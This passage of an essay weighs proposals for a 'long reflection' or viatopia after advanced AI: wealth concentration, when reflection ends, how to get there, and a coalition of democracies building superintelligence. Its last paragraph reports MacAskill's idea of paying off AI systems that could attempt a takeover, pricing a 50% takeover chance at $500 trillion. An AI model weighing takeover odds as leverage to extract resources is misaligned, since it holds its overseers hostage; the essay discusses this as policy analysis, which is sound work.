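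People's relative influence would also change during the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that patient people tend to save more and may gradually come to own most of the world. If two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth grows at 5% a year while the other's grows at 3%, the first will own about 98% of their combined wealth after 200 years, whether or not its values are better. Some ideas might also spread because they are catchy and discourage doubt, which would end the debate without resolving it.

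Nobody knows how people would tell when they had reflected enough. A fixed deadline could arrive before they had an answer, and a rule requiring agreement would let a small group delay the decision forever. If an AI declared the question settled, people would have to trust its judgement on the subject they disagreed about. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested never giving a final answer, so that even the distant future would be a step towards something better. Someone who wants a good life for everyone could accept that, but someone who wants the best possible outcome would eventually lose galaxies as the expansion of the universe carries more of them out of reach.

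### Getting there from here

Most of these proposals describe a destination, or a good place to wait, but include little about how to reach it. Nozick says he doesn't discuss tactics because readers will hardly be interested until they accept his framework. A commenter complained that *Stratified Utopia* starts from an appealing future and works backwards to arguments for it, a criticism its author accepted as fair. The commenter also argued that a real war over values would probably leave one winner with everything. MacAskill has left the concrete form of viatopia to later essays.

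The omission matters because the most dangerous time may come before any of these arrangements exist. Companies and governments that expect enormous wealth have a reason to grab as much power as they can before anyone sets the rules for sharing that wealth. Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised related doubts about viatopia. One saw too little public will to slow down. Another objected that there is no "we" who could hold the debate, since most people are unwilling or unable to take part, and called the hope of consensus itself utopian.

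In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says he would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than any single country, because one democracy could easily become authoritarian but all of them probably wouldn't. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 0.03%. The risks wouldn't be fully independent, because every government would face the same temptation from the technology, but a coalition should still be safer than one member acting alone.

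MacAskill also suggests bargaining with AI systems whose goals differ from ours while they might be able to seize power but couldn't be sure of succeeding. If an AI valued every dollar equally and had a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, it would want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. An AI that strongly preferred certainty might settle for a tiny fraction of that, much as people with comfortable lives rarely join a rebellion. He therefore wants developers to train AIs to prefer a guaranteed share of resources to a gamble on a larger one. The AI would also have to believe the offer, but no court would currently enforce such a deal, and an AI that has been through thousands of tests may have no way of knowing that this offer is real.
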